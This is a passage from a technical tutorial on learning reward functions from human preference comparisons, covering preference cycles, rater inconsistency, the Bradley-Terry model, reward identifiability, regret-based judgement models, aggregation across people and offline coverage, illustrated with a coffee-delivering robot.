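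The usual reply is to put the relevant history into the state. If the state at the table includes which arm the robot used at the counter, the owner can give 1 for switching arms and 0 otherwise. The same fix works for the promised blue cup and the guest. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes more systematic versions, including *reward machines*, which track the stage a task has reached, and *temporal logics*, which can state rules such as "never do this before that".

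Adding memory to the state works well when someone knows what to remember. One extra bit is enough for the two arms. Remembering everything takes far more memory, since the number of possible histories doubles with every choice between two arms. In offline learning, the log must also contain the fact to be remembered, and nobody can go back and record a promise that the microphone didn't pick up. With a fixed log, splitting each state in two also leaves about half as much data for each new state, so coverage gets worse.

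### Cycles

Adding history doesn't help if the preferences between whole trajectories go round in a circle. Suppose each delivery had a score $u$:

- A over B requires $u(A)>u(B)$.
- B over C requires $u(B)>u(C)$, so $u(A)>u(C)$.
- C over A requires $u(C)>u(A)$, which contradicts the line above.

No score of any kind fits all three judgements, whether or not it is a sum of rewards.

A group can produce a cycle even when each member is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people share the cup robot and rank three deliveries as follows:

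| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. The group therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. This cycle is called the *Condorcet paradox*. No reward can represent the majority's preferences, although one could represent the preferences of any single person in the group.

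The same table can describe one person if speed, tidiness and quietness replace Ana, Ben and Chloe. If the owner picks whichever delivery is better on two of the three, the owner's choices form the same cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, gives a similar explanation for cycles in human preferences, which is that different attributes dominate different comparisons.

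A cycle doesn't always prevent a sensible choice. If everyone prefers a fourth delivery, D, to the other three, the robot can choose D even though no score fits the votes among those three. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when no majority cycle exists, one option beats every other.

A fitted reward can fail to choose the majority's favourite even when the preferences contain no cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulated two people who ranked R over G over B and three who ranked B over R over G. B beats each alternative by three votes to two, but standard training on a learned reward gave almost all the probability to R. R wins 7 of its 10 individual comparisons, because everyone prefers it to G, while B wins 6.

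### How consistent people are

People do not always express the same preference when asked twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one response only "slightly better", they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons (58.6%), which is hard to distinguish from chance in such a small sample. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" judgements.

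The overall figure of 68% is only a little higher than the agreement Bansal and colleagues measured between different people. The two studies used different tasks and counted ties differently, but the figures suggest that some apparent disagreement between people comes from each person's own inconsistency.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistency in two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale, PRISM for chatbot responses and PluriHarms for how harmful a request is. They found pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. In PRISM, 20% of the pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% were. Some of the PluriHarms pairs differed in meaning, so a gap there was not always a mistake. But even among pairs with the same meaning, 16.7% had ratings more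 than 30 points apart.

One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm, and rated a differently worded request for much the same thing 0. These cases show how bad the labels can get, but the researchers picked them out as extremes. Both datasets also use ratings, which have problems that comparisons avoid.

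Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes the labels towards leniency, so these errors don't simply average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters improves reward models.

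Recent figures on how often preferences form cycles come from language models acting as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested three of them on sets of three long answers to a question and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time. These models are well behind today's best, and their rates are weak evidence about people.

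### Telling a cycle from noise

A single cycle is weak evidence of cyclical preferences, because ordinary mistakes can produce one. Suppose someone truly ranks A over B over C but gets each comparison wrong with probability $e$, independently. A cycle appears if only the A–C comparison is wrong, or if only that one is right:

$$P(\text{cycle})=(1-e)^2e+e^2(1-e)=e(1-e)$$

With an error rate of 30%, a consistent ranking produces a cycle 21% of the time. Error rates of about 5% to 19% would be enough to explain all the cycles in the three language models.

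Repeating each comparison many times and looking at the win rates can separate true cycles from mistakes. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) uses a standard definition of transitivity for noisy choices. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least half the time. Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A 60% of the time each has a true cycle. Mistakes alone wouldn't produce this pattern, because the person would still pick the better option more often than not.

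Most tests start by assuming transitivity and look for evidence against it. As Toyoda points out, finding too little evidence doesn't show that transitivity holds, since the sample may just be small. Toyoda's test instead assumes a violation and asks whether the data rule it out. Suppose a person compares each pair 100 times, and A beats B, B beats C and A beats C 60 times each. The cycle that fits these results best is one in which A really beats C only half the time. The test statistic measures how much worse this explains the 60 wins:

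$$2\times100\times\big(0.6\ln 1.2+0.4\ln 0.8\big)\approx 4.03$$

The threshold at the 5% level is 4.23, so even this orderly result isn't enough to confirm transitivity. With 61 wins for each pair, the statistic is about 4.88, which is high enough to confirm it. The test uses 300 judgements for three deliveries and assumes that they are independent, but a person may remember earlier answers. A test like this can't be run on a dataset in which people judge each pair once.

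*Voting with the Graph* (2025), which studies language-model judges, suggests that the same rock-paper-scissors pattern recurring across samples is another sign of a true cycle. Win rates are a safer guide, because noise can also produce one cycle more often than its opposite. In the example with 30% errors, the cycle A over B over C over A appears 14.7% of the time and the opposite cycle 6.3%.

Even a true cycle in the win rates may come from a mixture of consistent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in language models' preferences this way. A person might likewise use one ranking before work and another at a dinner party. If so, recording the occasion would make it possible to write a separate reward for each.

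### Options that don't compare

Completeness is the condition that philosophers dispute most directly. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, take an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who notes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. A reward function has to put every experience on one scale, and they ask how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast that way.

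Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a more serious example, in which someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may prefer neither option, yet not regard the two as equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap* and cite experiments that found such gaps.

Comparison data usually hide these gaps because people have to pick one option. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a choice between Lisbon and Barcelona. The data record the same choice whether someone picks Lisbon because they already prefer it, picks it arbitrarily because the options aren't comparable, or forms a preference for it by thinking it over. If the person picks arbitrarily each time, their answers also look like the mistakes of someone with a definite preference. *Why AI Safety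 Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that forced choices can therefore make a fully rational person look only partly rational.

A robot has to do something, so it can't avoid choosing between incomparable options, but a reward turns one arbitrary choice into a general rule for trading one thing against another. If the owner once shrugs and accepts a chipped cup to avoid waking the baby, a reward learned from that choice may set how many chipped cups equal an hour of sleep, and the robot would then apply that ratio to thousands of deliveries. Allowing people to answer "I can't say" would at least record which options they can't compare. A designer could also keep separate rewards for cups and sleep, as in *multi-objective* reinforcement learning. This can express goals that a single reward can't, but someone still has to supply a rule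 for choosing when the rewards conflict.

### Preferences that change or form on being asked

The owner's preferences may also change after labelling ends. A couple who valued speed last year may want a silent robot now that they have a baby. A reward learned from last year's comparisons will keep favouring speed, and adding the date to the state doesn't help without new judgements. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects more generally that current methods of training language models on human preferences treat them as uniform and fixed.

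A harder problem is that some preferences may not exist until someone asks about them. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on a long line of work in psychology and survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions had little relation to their earlier answers to the same questions. Other studies found that people respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", although they mean the same thing.

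Ghafouri and colleagues use these findings to separate kinds of inconsistency. Someone with no view about a greeting still has to enter a number, and that number carries no information about what the person values. Someone rating a neutral answer about a controversial celebrity may form a judgement on the spot, seeing the answer as balanced one day and evasive the next. Both reactions are real, so these ratings contain some information. Of 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave clearly different ratings to an identical response, the researchers put 25 in the "no view" group and 14 in the group of judgements formed on the spot, based on their own reading of the content.

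Checking for consistency also doesn't detect when raters understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and both may apply their reading consistently. Averaging their answers produces a reward for something neither had in mind.

### Reward as an approximation

Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of human irrationality by arguing that a person can have a coherent goal and still choose badly. This defends the theory, but it doesn't help someone who has only that person's choices to learn from.

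A more practical defence is that a reward can be useful without being exactly right. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference. They object to doing the same with answers that reflect no view or that follow the wording of the question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that utility functions are at best approximations of human preferences, but they acknowledge that a compact summary is valuable, since a complete list of comparisons would be enormous and would give little guidance about a situation that isn't on it. They consider learned rewards suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another, but unsuitable as a description of everything a person cares about. By that standard, a learned reward would be suitable for carrying coffee but not for advising someone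 on whether to emigrate.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes its reward model as a smooth approximation of preferences that are noisy and partly cyclical. The project looks for clusters of contradictory labels and corrects them or gives them less weight. This is sensible if the contradictions are mistakes, but it can also erase real disagreement.

How much an approximation loses depends on the deliveries involved. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the best-fitting scores are equal, so they predict a 50% chance for each choice, although the majority wins each one by two to one. If all three deliveries are acceptable, treating them as equal does little harm, and the reward can still rank them far above a broken cup. If the cycle is among the best options available, the scores don't show which to choose, and a method that uses the comparisons directly may do better.

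## What comparisons reveal about reward, and what they leave open

Suppose the cup robot's owner does have a reward in mind, or something close enough to be useful. The owner can't write it down but can say which of two deliveries was better. How much those answers reveal about the reward depends on how the owner turns it into a choice. Nobody can observe that process. Most methods assume it follows a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

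### From choices to scores

Give each delivery a hidden score $u$. When the owner compares A with B, suppose they sense the gap $u(A)-u(B)$ with some random error, and pick A if the sensed gap is above zero. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows which further assumptions lead to the *Bradley-Terry model*. The sensed gap must follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, with the true gap at its centre and a scale of 1. Then

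$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(u(A)-u(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Economists know the same formula as the binary logit model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. Turned around, it converts a win rate $p$ into a score gap, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

| How often A beats B | Score gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | 1 |
| 88% | 2 |
| 95% | 3 |
| 100% | no finite gap |

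The owner will judge most pairs only once, so there are usually no win rates to convert. A program instead looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual ones. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the *cross-entropy loss*, which training minimises:

$$L=-\sum_{\text{comparisons}}\ln\sigma\big(u(\text{winner})-u(\text{loser})\big)$$

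A model that gives every choice a 50% chance has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, per comparison. If the model predicts a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 when the person chooses the higher-scoring segment and 1.31 when they choose the other. To learn a reward for single steps, researchers usually replace $u$ with the sum of predicted rewards over the segment.

If A wins all ten of its comparisons with B, the total loss is 0.49 when their scores differ by 3 and 0.07 when they differ by 5. A wider gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap minimizes it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single solution, but the size of the gap then depends partly on the penalty.

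Large reward gaps are hard to measure even when people sometimes choose the lower-reward option. Estimating a gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 130 comparisons of the same pair, while estimating a gap of 5 with the same standard error takes about 3,800. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error in estimating it from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the reward.

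People's choices can also violate the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle. If someone picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each score gap is about 1. The gap between A and C is then about 2, so the model predicts that they pick A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, no set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces their choices.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training in such cases finds the scores whose predicted win rates are closest to the real ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. The choice of pairs therefore influences the scores. In this example, the fitted scores predict 66%, 66% and 80% if all three pairs are equally common, but the predictions stay close to 73%, 73% and 88% if the data rarely pair A with C.

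### Constants and carelessness

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every delivery's score changes no probability. It doesn't change the ranking of deliveries either, but adding a constant to the reward on every *step* can change which policy is best, as it did with the robot's 2-step and 5-step routes. Comparisons between two 20-step segments can't reveal such a constant, because a bonus of 1 per step adds 20 to both totals and leaves their difference unchanged.

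*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme case, in which a robot earns −1 per step until it reaches its goal. Adding a constant 2 to each step's reward changes it to +1 and makes avoiding the goal forever the best policy, but comparisons between segments of equal length stay exactly the same. To fix this, they extend segments past the end of the task with steps that earn zero. A segment that reaches the goal after 12 of its 20 steps then collects the constant 12 times, while one still under way collects it 20 times, so the constant no longer cancels. Comparing whole deliveries of different lengths also helps, because a bonus per step gives the 17-step delivery two more bonuses than the 15-step one.

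Comparisons also confuse the strength of a preference with the care that went into the judgement. Sawarni and colleagues use a model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold $a$. A cautious person has a higher threshold. If $\Delta$ is the reward gap, the chance of picking the better option is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2a\Delta}}$$

Only the product $a\Delta$ matters, so two quite different owners can make the same choices:

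| Owner | Threshold $a$ | Reward gap $\Delta$ | Picks the better delivery | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference, judged carelessly | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 0.19 |
| Weak preference, judged carefully | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |

If an owner is equally careful about everything, this ambiguity only rescales the whole reward. The best policy stays the same, although the scale still affects how pessimistic an algorithm such as conservative Q-learning is. If the owner is more careful about some things than others, the fitted reward also misjudges how bad they are relative to each other. Suppose a spill and a loud noise are equally bad, but the owner judges noise with half as much care. The fitted reward will then penalize one spill as much as two noises.

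The response times in the last column of the table may help, because the careful owner takes four times as long to choose. Sawarni and colleagues add response times to the training loss, and report better reward estimates than from choices alone on synthetic and partly synthetic data. The gain depends on how well the psychological model fits. *ResponseRank* (2025) warns that converting times directly into preference strengths assumes the same exact relationship across the whole dataset. Under that assumption, an owner who stops to answer the phone before choosing would seem almost indifferent because of the delay.

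### Which rewards remain possible

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask what would remain unknown after unlimited feedback from someone who follows the assumed rule exactly. Much of the answer involves *potential shaping*, which assigns any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and changes the reward to

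$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except at the two ends. Suppose we add 0.5 to the robot's reward when it enters the hallway and subtract 0.5 when it leaves. Without discounting, this changes the rewards of those two steps, but not the return of any delivery that starts and ends outside the hallway.

| Unlimited feedback | What it leaves open |
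|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry choices between segments of every length | rewards for steps that can't happen |
| Bradley-Terry choices between whole trajectories | potential shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every starting state, and rewards for steps the robot can never reach |
| The exact return of each whole trajectory | the same, with $\Phi=0$ at every starting state |
| Choices between gambles over whole trajectories | the same as for Bradley-Terry choices between whole trajectories, and the scale |
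| Error-free choices between segments | rewards for impossible steps, the scale, and in some tasks any change that keeps zero at zero and step rewards in the same order |

The Bradley-Terry rows assume a known noise level. Without it, the scale is open there too.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge who makes mistakes reveals more about reward than one who doesn't, because the rate of mistakes depends on the size of the gap in reward between the options. Error-free choices reveal only the order. Knox and colleagues show that the order alone may not determine the best policy. In their example, a safe route always earns 0, while a risky one earns −10 half the time and some positive amount the other half. The risky route is better on average if that amount is 11, but worse if it is 9. An error-free judge ranks the lucky outcome first, the safe one second and the unlucky one last in both cases,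 so no number of that judge's comparisons can show which route is better.

In principle, the rate of mistakes could show whether the prize is 11 or 9. But a Bradley-Terry judge would rarely make them, preferring the safe outcome to the lucky one about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11 and once in 8,100 if it is 9. A judge noisy enough to divide every gap by ten would pick the lucky outcome 75% of the time for a prize of 11 and 71% for a prize of 9, which is much easier to measure. Describing the odds and asking which route the person would choose would be simpler, because that is a choice between gambles.

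In a fixed environment, potential shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so it preserves which policy is best among those that an offline log supports. This matters because the log may not support the best policy overall, and two rewards that agree on the best policy can disagree about the second best.

The ambiguity is more serious when the environment changes. If every cup in the log had a lid, spills were impossible, so no comparison could constrain the reward for a spill. A robot that later carries open cups would rely on whatever value the reward model happened to give a spill. Skalse and colleagues note that all their results assume people judge in the way the algorithm expects, an assumption they consider unlikely to hold perfectly.

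### What people judge in a clip

Most methods assume that people compare *partial return*, the sum of rewards within each clip. Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 per step until the cup is on the table. In one two-step clip, it walks towards the table, and in another it walks away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that people will choose each equally often, though most people would surely prefer the first.

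In their 2022 study, Knox and colleagues propose that people judge *regret*, which measures how far each action fell short of the best one available:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The stars mean that the robot acts optimally afterwards. The clip in which the robot moves towards the table has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. With regret, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose the better clip 98% of the time.

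The partial return and regret models also differ in how they handle luck. A clip in which someone buys a lottery ticket and wins scores well under partial return but poorly under regret, because buying the ticket was a mistake. The two models predict the same preferences if outcomes involve no luck and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, so the choice between them matters most for short clips.

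Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of judgements based on regret is always enough to identify the best policies, even if the judge makes no errors. Judgements based on partial return have no such guarantee. The proof assumes that the judge can recognise the best action, which is hard for a novice watching a surgeon.

They also tested both models on people recruited online. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, with small costs for road surfaces and roadblocks and small gains for coins. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, along with all "can't tell" answers. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people:

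| Model | Loss per preference |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret fits people's choices better than partial return does, with a loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, but neither model fits very well. A model that always gave the person's actual answer a 57% chance would have a loss of 0.57, and a 54% chance corresponds to 0.62. When the difference in partial return was the same, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position, which partial return can't explain.

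The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, but rewards from both models always did so with about 180 or more. The researchers collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model, which without that batch did worse than random driving. The study covers one simple task whose reward the participants had been taught, so it is better evidence against partial return than for regret as a general account of human judgement.

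### When an advantage passes for a reward

Regret is the negative of the optimal advantage, $A^*=Q^*-V^*$, summed over the clip. If people judge clips by regret, most reward models in use have learned an approximation of $A^*$ rather than a reward, because their training assumes that people judge partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that this helps to explain why such models work as well as they do.

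This mistake is harmless if the learned advantages have no errors. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so a robot collects the highest possible total, 0, by always acting optimally. It doesn't need to plan ahead, because it can pick the action with the highest advantage in each state. Contrastive preference learning develops this idea.

Estimation errors can cause problems when a robot uses a learned advantage function as its reward. Suppose the function gives a small positive total for a lap around the kitchen. Without discounting, the robot can keep collecting reward by circling forever and never deliver the coffee. If every loop has a negative total, the reward favors ending the task as soon as possible, even when continuing is better. Adding a constant to every step doesn't affect a robot that just picks the action with the highest advantage,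 because the same action still ranks first.

Knox and colleagues compared the two uses of the learned function in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. The two uses performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those, whether the best loop's total was positive or negative predicted which would do better. Extending segments past the end of the task with zero-reward steps, as in the earlier study, brought the highest value in each state closer to 0 but did not completely remove the problem.

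### Teaching people to fit the model

A researcher can also leave the model alone and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with similar delivery tasks, again teaching participants the true reward first. They tested whether people's choices moved closer to the intended model than those of a control group:

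| What the researchers did | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | yes | yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | yes | yes |
| Taught it on one task, then used another | 10 | yes | no |
| Changed the question | 9 | slightly | no significant change |

Showing people the numbers requires already knowing the reward, so it only demonstrates that people are easy to influence. Teaching them is more practical, but calculating regret is hard work, and the researchers suspect that participants were too tired to apply what they had learned to a new task.

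The easiest change was to replace "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The effects were small, and rewording can have unintended effects. On a version of the task with random outcomes, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van was likely to end up, but the question significantly moved their choices towards regret.

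A closer fit between people's choices and the preference model also didn't guarantee a better reward. People who had learned to calculate partial return followed that model closely, but rewards learned from their choices did worse than those from the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's failure to identify the reward. They intended the training to change only how people express a fixed reward, which is plausible because they taught people that reward beforehand. An owner with only a vague idea of a good delivery might instead adopt what the training taught as a new preference.

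### Whose preferences the score represents

So far there has been one judge. Suppose a hundred people share the robot and compare X, a fast delivery with a slight tilt, with Y, a slow and level one. Sixty prefer X by 1 unit and forty prefer Y by 5. The average benefit of Y over X is

$$0.4\times5-0.6\times1=1.4$$

Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer X to Y by 1 unit of benefit, and the other 40 prefer Y. If everyone reliably picks what they prefer, X wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. If the 40 prefer Y by 1 unit, X is better on average by 0.2 units. If they prefer Y by more than 1.5 units, Y is better on average, but everyone's choices are the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

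Mistakes help here too. If each person follows a Bradley-Terry model on this scale, the sixty who slightly prefer X often choose Y by mistake, while the forty who strongly prefer Y almost never choose X. Y then wins 56% of the comparisons. But if everyone judges three times as decisively, X wins 57%.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how bad this can get. They put each person's benefits on a scale from 0 to 1 and write $\beta$ for how decisively people choose. If each person makes one comparison, then for every method there is some population in which the best option gives about $\beta/2$ times the average benefit that the method achieves. With $\beta=5$, the method achieves only about 40% of the best possible average benefit. For large $\beta$, the worst-case ratio for a single fitted reward is at least about twice as high, and it can grow exponentially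 with $\beta$ if the policy must also stay close to a reference policy. Offline algorithms often impose a similar restriction, so they may have the same problem, though the paper is about language models.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is judging or what day it is. They prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their average win rate against all the options. This is equivalent to *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks below it. This result explains why, in the simulation, training on a learned reward chose R even though a majority preferred B.

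Under this rule, the other deliveries in the log can decide the winner. Add Z, a slightly worse copy of Y. Everyone prefers Y to Z, and the forty still prefer both to X:

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y now has the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. If the sixty all lied and said they preferred Z to Y, Y's average would fall to 40% and X would win again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes that a pooled score reflects a rule for combining people's views that depends on how the data were sampled, not a neutral human preference.

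Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fit does rank options by average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent between options and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for each option. Small random differences in taste might meet this condition, but a minority with a lot at stake on one option would violate it.

### Predicting a range of scores

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which predicts a range of scores for each option. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the chance that A beats B becomes

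$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi_N\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi_N$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range suggests that something hidden is affecting the judgements. Another version spreads probability over a fixed list of possible scores.

They tested both versions on a public dataset of chatbot responses that combines two kinds of comparison. Some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but the reward model isn't given which question a labeller answered. The first version attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the responses when trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and 77% when trained only on harmlessness comparisons. On the combined data this fell to 53%, so the method detected the mixture without that information.

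The ranges also allow caution. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

| Reward model, trained on the combined data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| List of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
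| List of scores, using the bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking answers by the low end of the predicted range, which penalises anything that one group of labellers would strongly dislike. Predicting a range didn't help by itself. Ranking this way is sensible when labellers disagree about harm, but for X and Y it could lead the robot to choose a third delivery that nobody minds or particularly wants.

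A wide range doesn't show who disagrees, either. X would win 60% of the time if sixty people always chose X and forty always chose Y, but also if all hundred people each chose X 60% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that choices between two options can't identify such groups, and that identifying them requires people to rank at least three options. A ranking could reveal the forty who prefer Y, but not that they care five times as much as the other sixty.

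## What judgements of whole trajectories say about single steps

Suppose a delivery has only two steps, and at each step the cup robot goes slow (S) or fast (F). Either choice at the first step leads to the same middle state. The log contains equal numbers of two kinds of delivery, SS (slow throughout) and FF (fast throughout). When the owner compares one of each, SS wins 88% of the time, so under the Bradley-Terry model its score is higher by 2. Leaving discounting aside, at least two rewards fit:

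| Delivery | In the log? | Return under reward A (1 for each slow step) | Return under reward B (3 for a slow first step, 1 for a fast second step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | yes | 2 | 3 |
| FF | yes | 0 | 1 |
| SF | no | 1 | 4 |
| FS | no | 1 | 0 |

The robot should go slow at both steps under reward A, but slow and then fast under reward B. More comparisons can't distinguish the two rewards, because both predict that SS wins 88% of the time.

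Let $x$ be how much more a slow first step earns than a fast one, and $y$ the same difference at the second step. The comparisons establish only that $x+y=2$. SS is the best plan if $x$ is between 0 and 2, SF if $x$ is above 2, and FS if $x$ is below 0, so the owner's choices rule out only FF.

Reward labels on each step would distinguish A from B. The two steps of an SS delivery would have rewards of 1 and 1 under A, but 3 and 0 under B. SS and FF together contain both actions at both steps, so an algorithm could work out the return of SF by joining the first step of SS to the second step of FF at the middle state. Comparisons of one-step clips would also work if the owner judged each clip by the reward within it.

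### Two coverage coefficients

The log covers every step of SF but not SF itself. Two coefficients measure these kinds of coverage, and both compare how often a target policy $\pi$ does something with how often the log contains it:

$$C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{d^\mu_h(s,a)},\qquad C_{\text{traj}}(\pi)=\max_{\tau}\frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{d^\mu(\tau)}$$

Here $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, $d^\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that it produces the whole trajectory $\tau$, and $\mu$ is whatever produced the log. A coefficient of 1 is ideal, and an infinite one means that the target policy does something missing from the log.

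For a policy that always produces SF, the state-action coefficient is 2 because each of its two actions appears in half of the log. The trajectory coefficient is infinite because the full trajectory SF never appears in the log.

If the logger had instead tossed a coin at every step, each action would still appear half the time at each step, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ would still be 2. But all four deliveries would appear, each a quarter of the time, and $C_{\text{traj}}$ would be 4. The owner could then compare SS with SF, and would prefer SS 73% of the time under reward A and SF 73% of the time under reward B. These comparisons would distinguish the two rewards, which the original log can't do, even though the counts of single steps are the same in both logs.

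If the logging policy takes the target policy's action with probability $1/C$, independently at each of $H$ steps, then $C_{\text{sa}}=C$ and $C_{\text{traj}}=C^H$. For the random 20-step log in Jiang and Xie's example, $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2 and $C_{\text{traj}}$ is about a million.

### Planning for the worst reward that fits

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for learning from such comparisons. They allow any process to have produced the log, and the score may belong to the trajectory as a whole instead of being a sum over steps. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, has three stages:

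1. Find the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable.
2. Keep every candidate reward that explains the choices almost as well. Call this set $\mathcal{R}$.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable reward in the set:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[r(\tau)]\Big)$$

The second expectation is the average score of the logged deliveries. FREEHAND subtracts it because comparisons reveal only differences between scores. In the two-step case, the log's average is 1 under reward A and 2 under reward B:

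| Plan | Lead over the log, reward A | Lead over the log, reward B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SF | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| FS | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| FF | −1 | −1 | −1 |

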